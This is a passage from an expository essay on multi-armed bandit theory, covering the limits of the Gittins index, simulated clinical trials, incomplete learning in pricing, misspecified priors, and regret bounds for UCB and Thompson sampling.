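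Simulating an arm's future instead of working backwards performs poorly in this simple case. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) compares the two approaches at a discount factor of 0.8. The sampling estimates were always too high, and even the crudest version took about 100 times as long as a calculation like Edwards's.

In their tutorial *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) are less optimistic than Edwards about computing the index for arms in general. They consider it a significant open problem for arms whose state is one or more continuous quantities, although fast exact algorithms exist for arms with finitely many states. The two views are compatible because Edwards deals with Beta and normal beliefs, which can be described by two numbers.

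### Finite horizons

If the number of patients is fixed, the doctor could use the break-even rate for the number remaining as an index. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) defines such an index and shows how to compute it for normally distributed rewards. But choosing the arm with the largest break-even rate is not always optimal.

Suppose two patients are left, with beliefs Beta(1,1) about treatment 1 and Beta(6,5) about treatment 2. The break-even rates are 5/9 ≈ 0.556 and 19/34 ≈ 0.559, so the index rule starts with treatment 2. A failure would lower treatment 2's mean from 0.545 to 0.5, which only brings it level with treatment 1. The result therefore can't improve the second patient's treatment, and the expected total is 12/11 ≈ 1.091 cures. Starting with treatment 1 gives

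$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{6}{11} \approx 1.106 .$$

The rule goes wrong because an idle arm's break-even rate changes. While the first patient receives treatment 2, the rate for treatment 1 falls from 5/9 to 1/2 because only one patient remains. Under geometric discounting, the idle arm's rate would not change.

### Correlated arms

An index computed from one arm's belief leaves out what that arm reveals about the others. Suppose a known treatment cures 92% of patients. Of two new treatments, one cures everyone and the other nobody, and each is equally likely to be the good one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each new treatment by itself has an index of 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.909, so the index rule always uses the known treatment, for 9.2 expected discounted cures. But giving either new treatment to a single patient shows which one works, and the doctor can use that one from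 then on. This plan yields 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 expected discounted cures.

The index calculation assumes that if the new treatment fails, the doctor must fall back on a known one. Here, if one new treatment fails, the doctor learns that the other is perfect and can switch to it, which is worth more than falling back on the known one.

### Restless arms and the Whittle index

The proof also fails when arms change while nobody pulls them. Whittle named such arms "restless" in 1988. A farmer's field is an example, because an exhausted field recovers while it rests. Suppose the farmer can plant the field or take a job that pays 2 each season. If an exhausted field stayed exhausted while idle, its Gittins index would be 4, the value of its harvest. A farmer who compared 4 with 2 would plant it every season, for a discounted total of 40 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Taking the job whenever the field is exhausted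 brings in 69.7, because the field is fertile again the next season.

Whittle replaced the known arm with a subsidy $\lambda$ for each round in which an arm rests, and accounted for how resting changes the arm. The Whittle index of a state is the subsidy at which pulling and resting are equally good. It is 10 for the fertile field and about −5.8 for the exhausted one, so the farmer should let the exhausted field rest even if each season of rest cost up to 5.8. The job pays 2, which lies between these values, so the farmer should plant the field when it is fertile and work elsewhere when it is exhausted.

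If an arm does not change while idle, its Whittle index equals its Gittins index. For restless arms in general, pulling the arm with the largest Whittle index is a heuristic rather than an optimal policy. The index may not exist, because it requires that raising the subsidy for resting never makes resting less attractive in any state.

Finite-horizon bandits fit this framework if each arm's state includes the number of rounds left, because that number falls even when the arm is idle. Niño-Mora takes this approach in *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, as do Villar and colleagues. The resulting Whittle index is the break-even rate for the rounds remaining, so the two-patient example above also shows that the Whittle rule can be suboptimal.

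### A simulated trial with normally distributed outcomes

Clinical trials were the main practical motivation for Gittins and Jones, according to Smith and Villar's *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017). Smith and Villar used the index to run simulated trials modelled on TAILoR, a trial of a treatment for insulin resistance in people with HIV.

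Each patient's outcome followed a normal distribution with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ patients with an average outcome of $\bar{x}$, and with no prior information, a treatment's index is

$$\bar{x} + \sigma\,\nu(n, \gamma),$$

where $\nu$ comes from a table and falls towards zero as $n$ grows. Smith and Villar set $\gamma = 0.995$, and the best treatment was 0.545 standard deviations better than the control. They chose the number of patients so that a trial with equal randomisation would have 90% power to detect this difference. They ran each design 10,000 times.

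| Design | Two arms, 116 patients: share on best arm | Power | Four arms, 302 patients: share on best arm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Thompson sampling (modified) | 73% | 87% | 50% | 88% |
| Greedy | 76% | 17% | 49% | 11% |
| Gittins index | 88% | 24% | 77% | 23% |
| Gittins index, protected control | – | – | 57% | 87% |

The Gittins design was much better for the patients in the trial than equal randomisation, but it usually failed to establish which treatment was better. In about 5% of the two-arm trials, it dropped the better treatment after poor early results and ended up favouring the worse one, which can happen even under an optimal policy.

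It also raised the false positive rate. When the two treatments were equally good, a standard test would have shown the new one to be superior in about 11% of trials instead of the intended 5%. An arm that does badly at first gets no more patients, so its average stays low and the other arm looks better by comparison. Smith and Villar corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence, and the table includes the correction.

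In the protected design, a quarter of the patients in the four-arm trial receive the control treatment at random, and the index determines the treatment of the rest. This restored most of the lost power and still put more than twice as many patients on the best treatment as equal randomisation did. The loss of power matters less when few patients are outside the trial. For a rare disease, where most of the patients may be in the trial, Smith and Villar consider the unprotected index design among the best options. In a four-arm trial of only 64 patients, it put 54% of them on the best treatment, against 25% with equal randomisation. Power was low under both designs, at 12% with the index and 30% with equal randomisation.

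The finite size of the trials made little practical difference. Smith and Villar left out the Whittle index because in most trials it performed almost identically to the Gittins index and took longer to compute. An index design requires each patient's outcome to be known before the next patient is treated, which is a more serious obstacle. It is also almost entirely deterministic, so it lacks the protection against bias that randomisation provides.

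### Uses beyond bandits

Scully and Terenin state the index theorem for any collection of independent Markov chains, of which the decision-maker advances one at a time. The proof does not require an arm's state to be a belief. The theorem also holds without discounting if the process ends when one of the chains reaches a final state.

Their main example is Pandora's box, a search problem from economics. Each closed box costs something to open and contains a random prize, and the searcher can keep only one prize. Suppose the searcher has found a prize of 10 and can open two other boxes for 1 each. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. If the searcher could open only one more box, box 1 would be the better choice, with an expected result of 11 after the opening cost, against 10.6 for box 2.

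A box's index is the value of the prize in hand at which opening the box just breaks even. For box 1 this is 12, because $\tfrac12(14-12) = 1$, and for box 2 it is 13, because $\tfrac15(18-13) = 1$. The searcher should therefore open box 2 first, and then box 1 if box 2 is empty. This order yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

The same theory gives the order in which a single server should process jobs to minimise their average delay when jobs arrive at random at a constant rate. Scully and Terenin also recommend the index as a design principle for problems where it is not optimal, including some with correlated options. For each uncertain option, one finds a known reward of equal value, then picks the option with the highest such reward. They report that this often performs well, although it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

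*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) applies the idea to choosing a language model for a task. Each arm is a configuration, which combines a model, a prompting method and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Pulling an arm runs its configuration on a small batch of test questions, at a cost that depends on the model. The aim is to find a good configuration without paying to run all of them on every question. As with Pandora's box, the payoff is the quality of the final choice minus the total cost of the pulls.

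They tested the method on stored results from several benchmarks, including one with 122 configurations and 1,000 mathematics questions. The recommended configuration was often nearly as good as the best one after 1% to 2% of the cost of a full evaluation. The method's stopping rule typically ended the search at 1% to 10% of that cost. On some subjects with few questions, competing methods that use similarities between configurations did slightly better.

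The optimality theorem covers only part of this procedure. It assumes that the evaluator must finish testing a configuration before choosing it, but Xie and colleagues also allow recommendations based on partial results. It also assumes that the arms are independent, but configurations that share a model are likely to have similar scores. Xie and colleagues leave better use of these correlations to future work.

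## Why an optimal learner can settle on the wrong arm, 1974 to today

The Gittins index shows when an untested arm is worth trying. An arm that fails this test may still be the best one available. Rothschild (1974) found this in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* by studying a seller who does not know how many customers will buy at each price.

A seller picks from a finite list of prices to maximise expected discounted profit. Each price is an arm, and each customer either buys or leaves. In two theorems that Qu and colleagues summarise, Rothschild proved that a seller following the optimal policy eventually settles on a single price with probability one, and that with positive probability another price would have been more profitable. Economists call settling on a less profitable price incomplete learning.

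### How the seller gets stuck

Suppose every customer will pay $7.20, and the seller is considering charging $10. The share $p$ of customers who would pay $10 has a uniform prior, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The higher price earns more on average if $p$ is above 0.72, which has probability 28%. But the index of Beta(1,1) is 0.7029, so the chance to test $10 is worth only as much as a sure $7.03 per customer. The optimal seller therefore charges the first customer $7.20. This sale reveals nothing about $p$, so the seller faces the same choice with every later customer.

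If $p$ is above 0.72, it averages 0.86, and the seller loses $1.40 per customer on average. The prior probability of this is 0.28, so the expected loss is 0.28 × $1.40, or about $0.39 per customer. This loss is the same for every customer, so the Bayesian regret grows in proportion to the number of customers.

Learning can also stop after a decision-maker has tried both arms. Suppose a doctor has uniform priors on two treatments, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. Treatment 1 actually cures 90% of patients and treatment 2 cures 70%. The doctor happens to start with treatment 1, and the first patient does not recover, which has a 10% probability. The index of treatment 1 drops to 0.5001, so the doctor switches to treatment 2, whose index is 0.7029. If treatment 2 cures its first patient, the doctor will leave it only if its failures at some point outnumber its successes by two, which has a probability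 of (0.3/0.7)³, or about 8%. The doctor therefore has at least a 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.92 ≈ 6% chance of using the worse treatment forever because of one patient. Nobody else receives treatment 1 in that case, so the doctor never learns that it is better.

### Is discounting or Bayesian reasoning to blame?

Qu and colleagues contrast this behaviour with Robbins's principle of returning to every arm infinitely often. They point out that the Gittins policy can have linear regret, and that it can do far worse than Thompson sampling when rewards are not discounted.

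The seller set out to maximise discounted revenue and has done so. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 44 customers carry 99% of the total weight. Suppose a second seller charges the first 100 customers $7.20 and then starts testing $10 on a sparse schedule like Robbins's. This seller eventually finds the better price, and the tests cost at most a fifth of a cent in discounted revenue. The two sellers earn almost the same discounted revenue, but the gap between their regrets can grow without limit.

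Easley and Kiefer (1989) proved a general version of this in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*. For any loss, however small, some policy loses no more than that and still learns every parameter that the data could in principle reveal. Other policies within the same limit behave very differently in the long run.

I take the reply to be correct, but it leaves open whether anyone should want to maximise that sum.

 

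A discount factor of 0.9 per customer is extremely low for a shop. With 1,000 customers a year and an interest rate of 5%, the factor per customer is about 0.99995. Even at 0.99, the index of the untested price is 0.8699, so the seller would test $10 unless the known price were above $8.70. A cutoff like this exists for every discount factor below 1, but it approaches $10 as the seller becomes more patient. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023), which studies problems such as repeatedly hiring teams of workers, Francetich and Kreps deliberately discount rewards, although most of the bandit literature does not.

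Bayesian reasoning does not cause the linear regret. With the same uniform prior and 40 customers who all count equally, the break-even rate is 0.811, so the seller tests $10. For any fixed number of undiscounted rounds, the Bayes-optimal policy by definition has the lowest possible Bayesian regret. The two-stage experiments that Cheng and Berry studied bring the average loss per patient toward zero as the number of patients grows, so the optimal policy must do so too.

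Learning can also fail without a prior. Suppose a gambler pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average. If the best arm fails on its first pull and another succeeds, the gambler never returns to the best arm, because the other arm's average can never fall to zero. Groups of people can get stuck in a similar way. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) considers people who choose one after another, give the future little weight, and are reluctant to experiment for the benefit of those who come later. Such a group may converge on an inferior option.

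Discounting does not always lead to the wrong arm, either. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies*, studied independent arms that each have one of the same two reward distributions. For these arms, the greedy policy is optimal at every discount factor and cannot settle on a bad arm while a good one is available. If it kept using a bad arm, the probability that this arm was good would fall towards zero, and eventually below the corresponding probability for any arm it had abandoned. The seller in the pricing example can settle on the wrong price because $7.20 lies between the best and the worst that the other price could earn.

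### Later results on incomplete learning

In a second paper, *Denumerable-Armed Bandits* (1992), Banks and Sundaram allowed any finite or countably infinite number of independent arms, each with finitely many possible reward distributions, or types. They proved that any arm an optimal policy selects, at any time, has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. This probability is higher for better types if higher rewards are always evidence of a better type, but otherwise it may not be. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) also showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a general model with independent arms.

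Rothschild's seller had a finite list of prices, but a seller who can adjust the price slightly can also stop learning. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) shows how. In one of its examples, the seller knows that the probability of a sale at price $x$ is either $1.4 - 0.9x$ or $0.8 - 0.3x$. Both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale at $x = 1$, so the seller learns nothing about which is correct by charging $1.

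If the seller gives the second line a probability of 2/3, the expected demand is $1 - 0.5x$, and a price of $1 maximises expected revenue. A greedy seller with this belief charges $1 forever and never changes the belief. This seller earns an average of 50 cents per customer, whereas one who knew the right line would earn 54.4 or 53.3 cents. Harrison and colleagues show that two modified versions of the greedy policy keep the total expected loss below a fixed bound, however many customers arrive. Their analysis relies on the seller learning the right line exponentially fast at prices where the two lines clearly differ.

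In 1984, the economist McLennan showed that even the optimal policy can converge to the uninformative price if the seller discounts future revenue. The expected revenue lost through a small change in price and the value of the information it produces are both proportional to the square of the change, so making the test smaller does not make it more worthwhile. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how much weight the seller gives to revenue from later customers.

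Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that under general conditions beliefs converge, though not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some problems and not in others. The loss from incomplete learning is less clear. According to *Guarantees in Price Experimentation*, existing models do not describe whether the final price is above or below the one an informed monopolist would charge, or by how much.

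### When the prior is wrong

So far the prior has fairly described what the seller could expect. Bayes-optimality guarantees only the best average over that prior, so if the prior is badly calibrated, the policy may do poorly even on average.

Suppose the known price is $6, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as before. A seller tests $10 only if its index is above 0.6, the ratio of the two prices. With a uniform prior the index is 0.7029, so the seller tests $10. With the more pessimistic prior Beta(1,2) the index is 0.5001, so the seller never tests it. If 80% of customers would in fact pay $10, the pessimistic seller loses an average of $2 per customer forever. The pessimistic prior prevents the seller from collecting the data that would correct it, so the common claim that enough data will outweigh any reasonable prior does not apply here.

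An optimist's mistake is easier to correct. With the prior Beta(4,1), the index is 0.8723, and the seller charges $10. If nobody will pay that much, three refusals lower the index to 0.5809, and the seller goes back to $6 after losing $18 in sales.

One can bound the average cost of a wrong prior. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total-variation distance between the prior used and the correct one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are $H$ rounds, changing the prior alters the expected total of any fixed policy by at most $H\varepsilon$. Write $J$ and $J'$ for expected totals under the correct and the wrong prior, and $\pi^*$ and $\pi'$ for the policies that are optimal under each. Then

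$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; J'(\pi') - H\varepsilon \;\ge\; J'(\pi^*) - H\varepsilon \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - 2H\varepsilon .$$

The wrong prior therefore reduces the Bayes-optimal policy's reward by at most $2\varepsilon$ per round on average. The middle step holds because $\pi'$ is optimal under the wrong prior. Thompson sampling is not generally optimal under any prior, so it needs a different argument. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves that over $H$ rounds, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most order $H^2\varepsilon$ in reward compared with Thompson sampling with the correct prior, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the first bound totals 0.2 and the second is of order 10. Both are upper bounds, so this does not prove that Thompson sampling is more sensitive to a wrong prior.

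### Learning with two wrong models

If the prior gives the truth no weight, $\varepsilon$ can be as large as 1, and these bounds are useless. Data cannot raise a prior probability of zero. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes how Thompson sampling behaves in the simplest such case, with two arms and two models, neither of which needs to be correct.

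They apply their results to a seller who misjudges how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the seller can charge $6 or $4 and considers two models of average demand. The table also gives three markets in which both models are wrong.

| | Demand at $6 | Demand at $4 | More profitable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-demand model | 6 | 8 | $6 |
| Low-demand model | 2 | 4 | $4 |
| Market A | 4.5 | 5.5 | $6 |
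| Market B | 3 | 7 | $4 |
| Market C | 4.2 | 6.6 | $4 |

Actual demand varies around its average with normally distributed noise. Each observation then shifts the belief, on average, towards the model whose prediction at that price is closer to the true average.

In market A, sales at $6 fit the high-demand model better, and $6 is the best price under that model. Likewise, sales at $4 fit the low-demand model better, and $4 is the best price under that model. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming. The seller eventually becomes certain of one model, and early luck determines which. If it is the low-demand model, the seller earns an average of $22 per period instead of $27.

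In market B, each price produces evidence against the model that recommends it. Demand at $6 is lower than expected, which favours the low-demand model, but demand at $4 is higher than expected, which favours the high-demand model. The seller's belief therefore never settles, however much data the seller collects. With these figures, the seller charges each price half the time and brings in an average of $23, although charging $4 every time would bring in $28.

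In market C, the high-demand model fits the data better than its rival at both prices, so the seller becomes certain of it. The seller then charges $6, the best price under that model, and earns $25.20, although $4 would earn $26.40.

More patience would not have helped the seller who settled on $4 in market A, because the sales there keep supporting the low-demand model. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) proved that if a misspecified Bayesian's choices settle down, they settle on a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. In such an equilibrium, the action must be the best one for the next round under a model that best fits the data the action produces. Both prices meet this requirement in market A, but neither does in market B. Dai and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Fudenberg and co-authors in which a short-sighted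 learner's beliefs converge but a patient learner's may not.

### Better priors and more cautious objectives

The most direct remedy is to give some weight to more possibilities. If the seller in market A added a third model that predicted 4.5 and 5.5, that model would fit best at either price, and the seller would end up charging $6. But it is hard to know which possibilities to add, and every addition makes the Bayes-optimal policy harder to compute.

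Past problems can supply a prior. Suppose a seller has tried $10 on many similar products, and the share of customers who bought averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across products. Beta(12,12) has this mean and standard deviation. Its index is below 0.5454, the index of Beta(8,8), so a seller who can get $6 for the next product should not test $10 on it, although a seller with a uniform prior would. A hierarchical prior incorporates past results within a single Bayesian calculation by giving the two unknown Beta parameters a prior of their own, so results for one product also change the forecasts for the others.

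*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors* uses its bound to give guarantees for priors estimated from earlier tasks. As the estimate improves, $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and so does the possible loss. However, the earlier tasks must resemble the new one and must have included exploration. For example, a seller who has never charged $10 for anything has no records from which to estimate demand at that price.

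In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested alternatives to the usual normal prior on network weights in Bayesian deep Q-learning, where a neural network estimates the future reward from each action. They trained networks on 18 benchmark tasks and found that extreme weights were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, improved performance, and a prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks did better still. They also found that the usual assumption of normally distributed prediction errors was often false, a problem that a better prior cannot fix.

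Someone who does not trust any single prior can instead choose the policy with the best worst case over several. *Guarantees in Price Experimentation* takes a related approach and derives a pricing rule with the highest possible profit guarantee. But this caution can discourage learning. For the seller with a known price of $6 who can't decide between the uniform prior and Beta(1,2), never testing $10 is worth $60 in discounted revenue under both priors, and any policy that tests it is worth less under Beta(1,2). The policy with the best worst case is therefore never to test. A seller who wanted to limit worst-case regret would test $10, because never testing it loses $40 if every customer would have paid that price, whereas trying it on one customer costs at most $6.

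## Regret and the return of Thompson sampling, 1985 to today

Someone who does not trust any prior can judge a policy by its regret at every possible set of success rates. Robbins did this in 1952, but he asked only that the average regret per patient shrink to zero, which even very wasteful policies can achieve. In 1985 Lai and Robbins looked for the slowest growth in total regret that a policy can achieve at every set of success rates.

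### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Let $\mu^*$ be the highest mean reward, $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ the gap between the best arm and arm $i$, and $N_i(T)$ the number of times a policy pulls arm $i$ in $T$ rounds. The regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)] .$$

Each pull of an inferior arm increases regret by that arm's gap on average. Bayesian regret is the average of $R(T)$ over the prior, and the Bayes-optimal policy for $T$ rounds minimises it.

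"Always treatment 1" has zero regret whenever treatment 1 is better. Lai and Robbins therefore considered only policies whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$, whatever the true rates are. For successes and failures, in the form that Agrawal and Goyal use in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, every such policy satisfies

$$R(T) \;\ge\; \Big[\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{D(\mu_i \,\|\, \mu^*)} + o(1)\Big] \ln T, \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

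where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $T$ grows. In words, the regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the rate depends on how hard it is to tell each inferior arm from the best one.

Suppose treatment 1 cures 90% of patients and treatment 2 cures 70%. Then $D(0.7\,\|\,0.9) \approx 0.154$, and the doctor must give treatment 2 to about $6.5 \ln T$ patients on average, which is 45 of the first thousand and 90 of the first million. Each tenfold increase in the number of patients adds about 15 who get treatment 2, and so about 3 fewer cures. The bound is asymptotic, so these figures describe a rate of growth and are not strict minimums.

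The logarithm comes from the strength of evidence the doctor needs before giving up on a treatment. After 45 patients with a cure rate of 70%, the results are about 1,000 times as likely if the true rate is 70% as if it is 90%. But a treatment whose true rate is slightly above 90% could produce the same results by bad luck, and a doctor who then abandoned it would give everyone else the wrong treatment. With ten times as many patients to treat, the evidence has to be about ten times as strong, which takes 15 more patients.

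The Gittins policy with a fixed discount factor does not meet Lai and Robbins's condition. In the earlier example with these two treatments, the doctor had at least a 6% chance of using treatment 2 forever. Over a million patients, that alone means at least 12,000 fewer cures on average, compared with about 18 fewer at the Lai–Robbins rate.

### Upper confidence bounds

Lai and Robbins also constructed policies that attain their bound. For each arm, such a policy computes an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest mean reward that the data still make plausible, and it pulls the arm with the highest bound. These bounds were hard to compute. UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, uses a simpler score in round $t$:

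$$\text{average reward of arm } i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_i}} .$$

An arm can have a high score because it has done well or because the doctor knows little about it. If the arm is good, pulling it gives good results immediately, and if not, the results soon lower its score. Because $\ln t$ keeps growing, the doctor eventually returns to every arm, including any whose early results were unlucky.

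In the example, after 1,000 patients, the scores of the two treatments are level when about 130 patients have received treatment 2, so UCB1 explores a good deal more than the Lai–Robbins rate requires. Its proven guarantee is looser still. Agrawal and Goyal give it as

$$R(T) \le 8 \ln T \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{1}{\Delta_i} + \Big(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_i \Delta_i .$$

For 1,000 patients this allows a loss of 277 cures, more than the 200 a doctor would lose by giving everyone treatment 2. For a million patients it allows a loss of 553, far fewer than the 200,000 that doctor would lose.

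### Bayesian policies by the same standard

In 1987 Lai connected the two standards. He studied policies that use upper confidence bounds and attain the 1985 limit for a family of reward distributions that includes success-or-failure rewards. Russo and Van Roy (2013) note in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* that such policies can also be asymptotically efficient in Bayesian regret, meaning that the ratio of their Bayesian regret to that of the Bayes-optimal policy approaches one as the horizon grows.

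Lattimore's *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* starts instead from a Bayesian policy and examines its regret at fixed parameter values. The policy pulls the arm with the largest break-even rate for the number of rounds remaining. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and a flat prior, Lattimore proves that its regret over $n$ rounds is at most a constant times

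$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \Big(\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \Delta_i\Big).$$

For any other normal prior that treats the arms as independent and leaves some uncertainty about each, the regret grows at the same logarithmic rate once the horizon is long enough. With two arms, both results also hold for the Bayes-optimal policy.

Incomplete learning does not prevent this, because the value of exploration keeps growing with the horizon when rewards are not discounted. A bad prior can still have a severe effect at moderate horizons. Lattimore points out that if a prior makes regret unusually low when one particular arm is best, it must make regret much higher when another arm is best.

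The index also depends on how many rounds are left. In Lattimore's approximation, an arm with ten pulls gets an exploration bonus of about 0.70 with 1,000 rounds left, 0.32 with 100 left and none with 10 left. The UCB bonus for the same arm is 1.17 in round 900 of 1,000 and still rising. In simulations of 1,000 and 10,000 rounds with two, five and ten arms, the index policy did much better than both UCB and Thompson sampling.

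### The experiments of 2010 and 2011

The bandit literature had largely ignored Thompson's 1933 rule until two sets of experiments drew attention to it. Scott's *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit* (2010) considered website tests at Google. Each arm is a version of a page, and a success is a visitor who does what the site's owner wants, such as buying something.

Scott simulated 100 tests of ten pages, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 10%. Results arrived in batches of about 1,000 visits. A test ended when one page had a 95% posterior probability of being the best, or after 100 batches. Showing all the pages equally often lost more than ten times as many successes as Thompson sampling. Greedy policies also performed badly with batches. Their prior treated all rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely, so any untried page had a higher estimated success rate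 than the pages with data, and the policies showed each page in turn for a whole batch.

Thompson sampling did worse when each result arrived before the next visit. Over 10,000 visits, it earned the least of the four policies that Scott compared, and the Gittins index with a discount factor of 0.999 earned the most. But Thompson sampling's results varied least, and it was using the best page at the end more often than the other policies were. Even the Gittins policy was not Bayes-optimal in this test, because Scott counted undiscounted rewards and drew the true rates from a much narrower range than the prior covered.

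The strongest case for Thompson sampling came from problems with related arms, because a Gittins index cannot use the connections between them. Scott simulated 120 pages that combined four design features, such as font and background colour, so that 11 parameters determined all the success rates. Thompson sampling lost an average of 166 successes in 10,000 visits when it used a model of these features, compared with 745 when it treated the pages as unrelated.

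A year later, *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, by Chapelle and Li at Yahoo, compared the method with UCB policies. In simulations with 10 or 100 arms, the best arm succeeded 50% of the time and the others 40% or 48%, depending on the simulation. Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB, and its regret grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate.

They also simulated delayed feedback, using ten items whose success rates varied and which were occasionally replaced. With immediate feedback, the average regret over a million rounds was 24,145 for UCB and 9,105 for Thompson sampling. When feedback arrived only every 1,000 rounds, the figures were 226,220 and 59,256. Between updates, a deterministic policy such as UCB repeats the same choice, even a bad one, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices over several arms.

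For a more realistic test, Chapelle and Li used real advertisements, users and web pages, but simulated the clicks with a model they had fitted to real clicks and then altered. The policies chose among an average of 1,364 eligible advertisements. The table gives each policy's regret in click rate at the best setting tried.

| Policy | Regret (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 31.95 |
| Greedy | 5.00 |
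| Greedy with occasional random choices | 4.98 |
| UCB adapted to this model | 4.14 |
| Thompson sampling | 3.81 |
| Thompson sampling, half the standard deviation | 3.72 |

The greedy policy did surprisingly well, possibly because the changing mix of users and pages made it try different advertisements anyway. The last row shows the result of drawing parameters from a narrower distribution than the posterior, which reduces exploration. This often lowered regret in the earlier simulations too, but in some runs regret became very large.

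In a final test, Chapelle and Li used records of 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page, where visitors had seen articles picked at random from a pool of about 20. This randomisation let them estimate, without bias, how many clicks another policy would have received. When feedback took an hour to arrive, Thompson sampling got significantly more clicks than the other policies.

### Proofs of logarithmic regret

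Chapelle and Li suspected that Thompson sampling was unpopular because so little theory supported it. The existing proofs showed only that its average regret per round shrinks to zero. In 2012, Agrawal and Goyal proved the first logarithmic bound. With two arms, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln T}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\Delta^3} .$$

The proof treats the true success rates as fixed and uses the uniform prior only as part of the algorithm. The bound therefore holds for every pair of different rates, including pairs a Bayesian would consider unlikely.

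The main difficulty is that the best arm may do badly at first through bad luck. A UCB policy adds a bonus to every arm, which brings a neglected arm back. Thompson sampling has no such bonus, and its random draw may be above or below the arm's average. Suppose treatment 1 cures 90% of patients but fails on its first patient, while treatment 2 cures 70% and the doctor has already tried it many times. The belief about treatment 1 is Beta(1,2), and its draw exceeds 0.7 with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$. On average, about ten patients will receive treatment 2 before treatment 1 gets another chance.

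After $j$ failures in a row, the average wait is about $1/0.3^{\,j+1}$ patients. But the chance of such a run is only $0.1^j$, which shrinks faster than the wait grows, so these runs add only a limited amount to the regret. Agrawal and Goyal prove this for all possible early results. After about $24 \ln T/\Delta^2$ pulls of the inferior arm, its draws stay close to its true mean, and the proof bounds the total wait between later pulls of the best arm.

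Later in 2012, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved that when each reward is a success or a failure, Thompson sampling attains the Lai–Robbins bound exactly in the limit. In the example, its regret therefore grows like $1.3 \ln T$.

### A bound from probability matching

Russo and Van Roy found a much simpler way to bound Bayesian regret. Their argument works for any prior, including one that makes the arms related. Let $A^*$ be the truly best arm, $A_t$ the arm that Thompson sampling pulls in round $t$, and $H_t$ the history before that round. Given $H_t$, $A_t$ and $A^*$ have the same distribution, because Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the posterior probability that it is best.

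Now let $U_t(a)$ be any upper confidence bound computed from the history. Because $A_t$ and $A^*$ have the same distribution, $U_t(A_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ have the same expected value given $H_t$. One can therefore add the first and subtract the second without changing the expected regret of the round:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{A^*} - \mu_{A_t}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{A^*} - U_t(A^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[U_t(A_t) - \mu_{A_t}\big].$$

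The first term is positive only if the best arm's mean lies above its confidence bound, which is rare. If the confidence interval for the pulled arm contains that arm's mean, the second term is at most the width of the interval. The rest of the proof adds up these widths for rewards between 0 and 1.

1. Choose intervals so that each arm's interval holds in all $T$ rounds except with probability $1/T$. A failure costs at most $T$, so failures on the $K$ arms add at most $K$ to the regret.
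2. After $m$ pulls of an arm, the width is at most $2\sqrt{(2+6\ln T)/m}$. Since $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt{N}$ is at most $2\sqrt N$, an arm with $N_a$ pulls contributes at most $4\sqrt{(2+6\ln T)\,N_a}$, plus 1 for its first pull.
3. The pulls add up to $T$, so the sum of $\sqrt{N_a}$ over the arms is largest when they share the pulls equally, and it is at most $\sqrt{KT}$.

With more than $K$ rounds, the Bayesian regret is therefore at most

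$$2K + 4\sqrt{KT\,(2 + 6 \ln T)},$$

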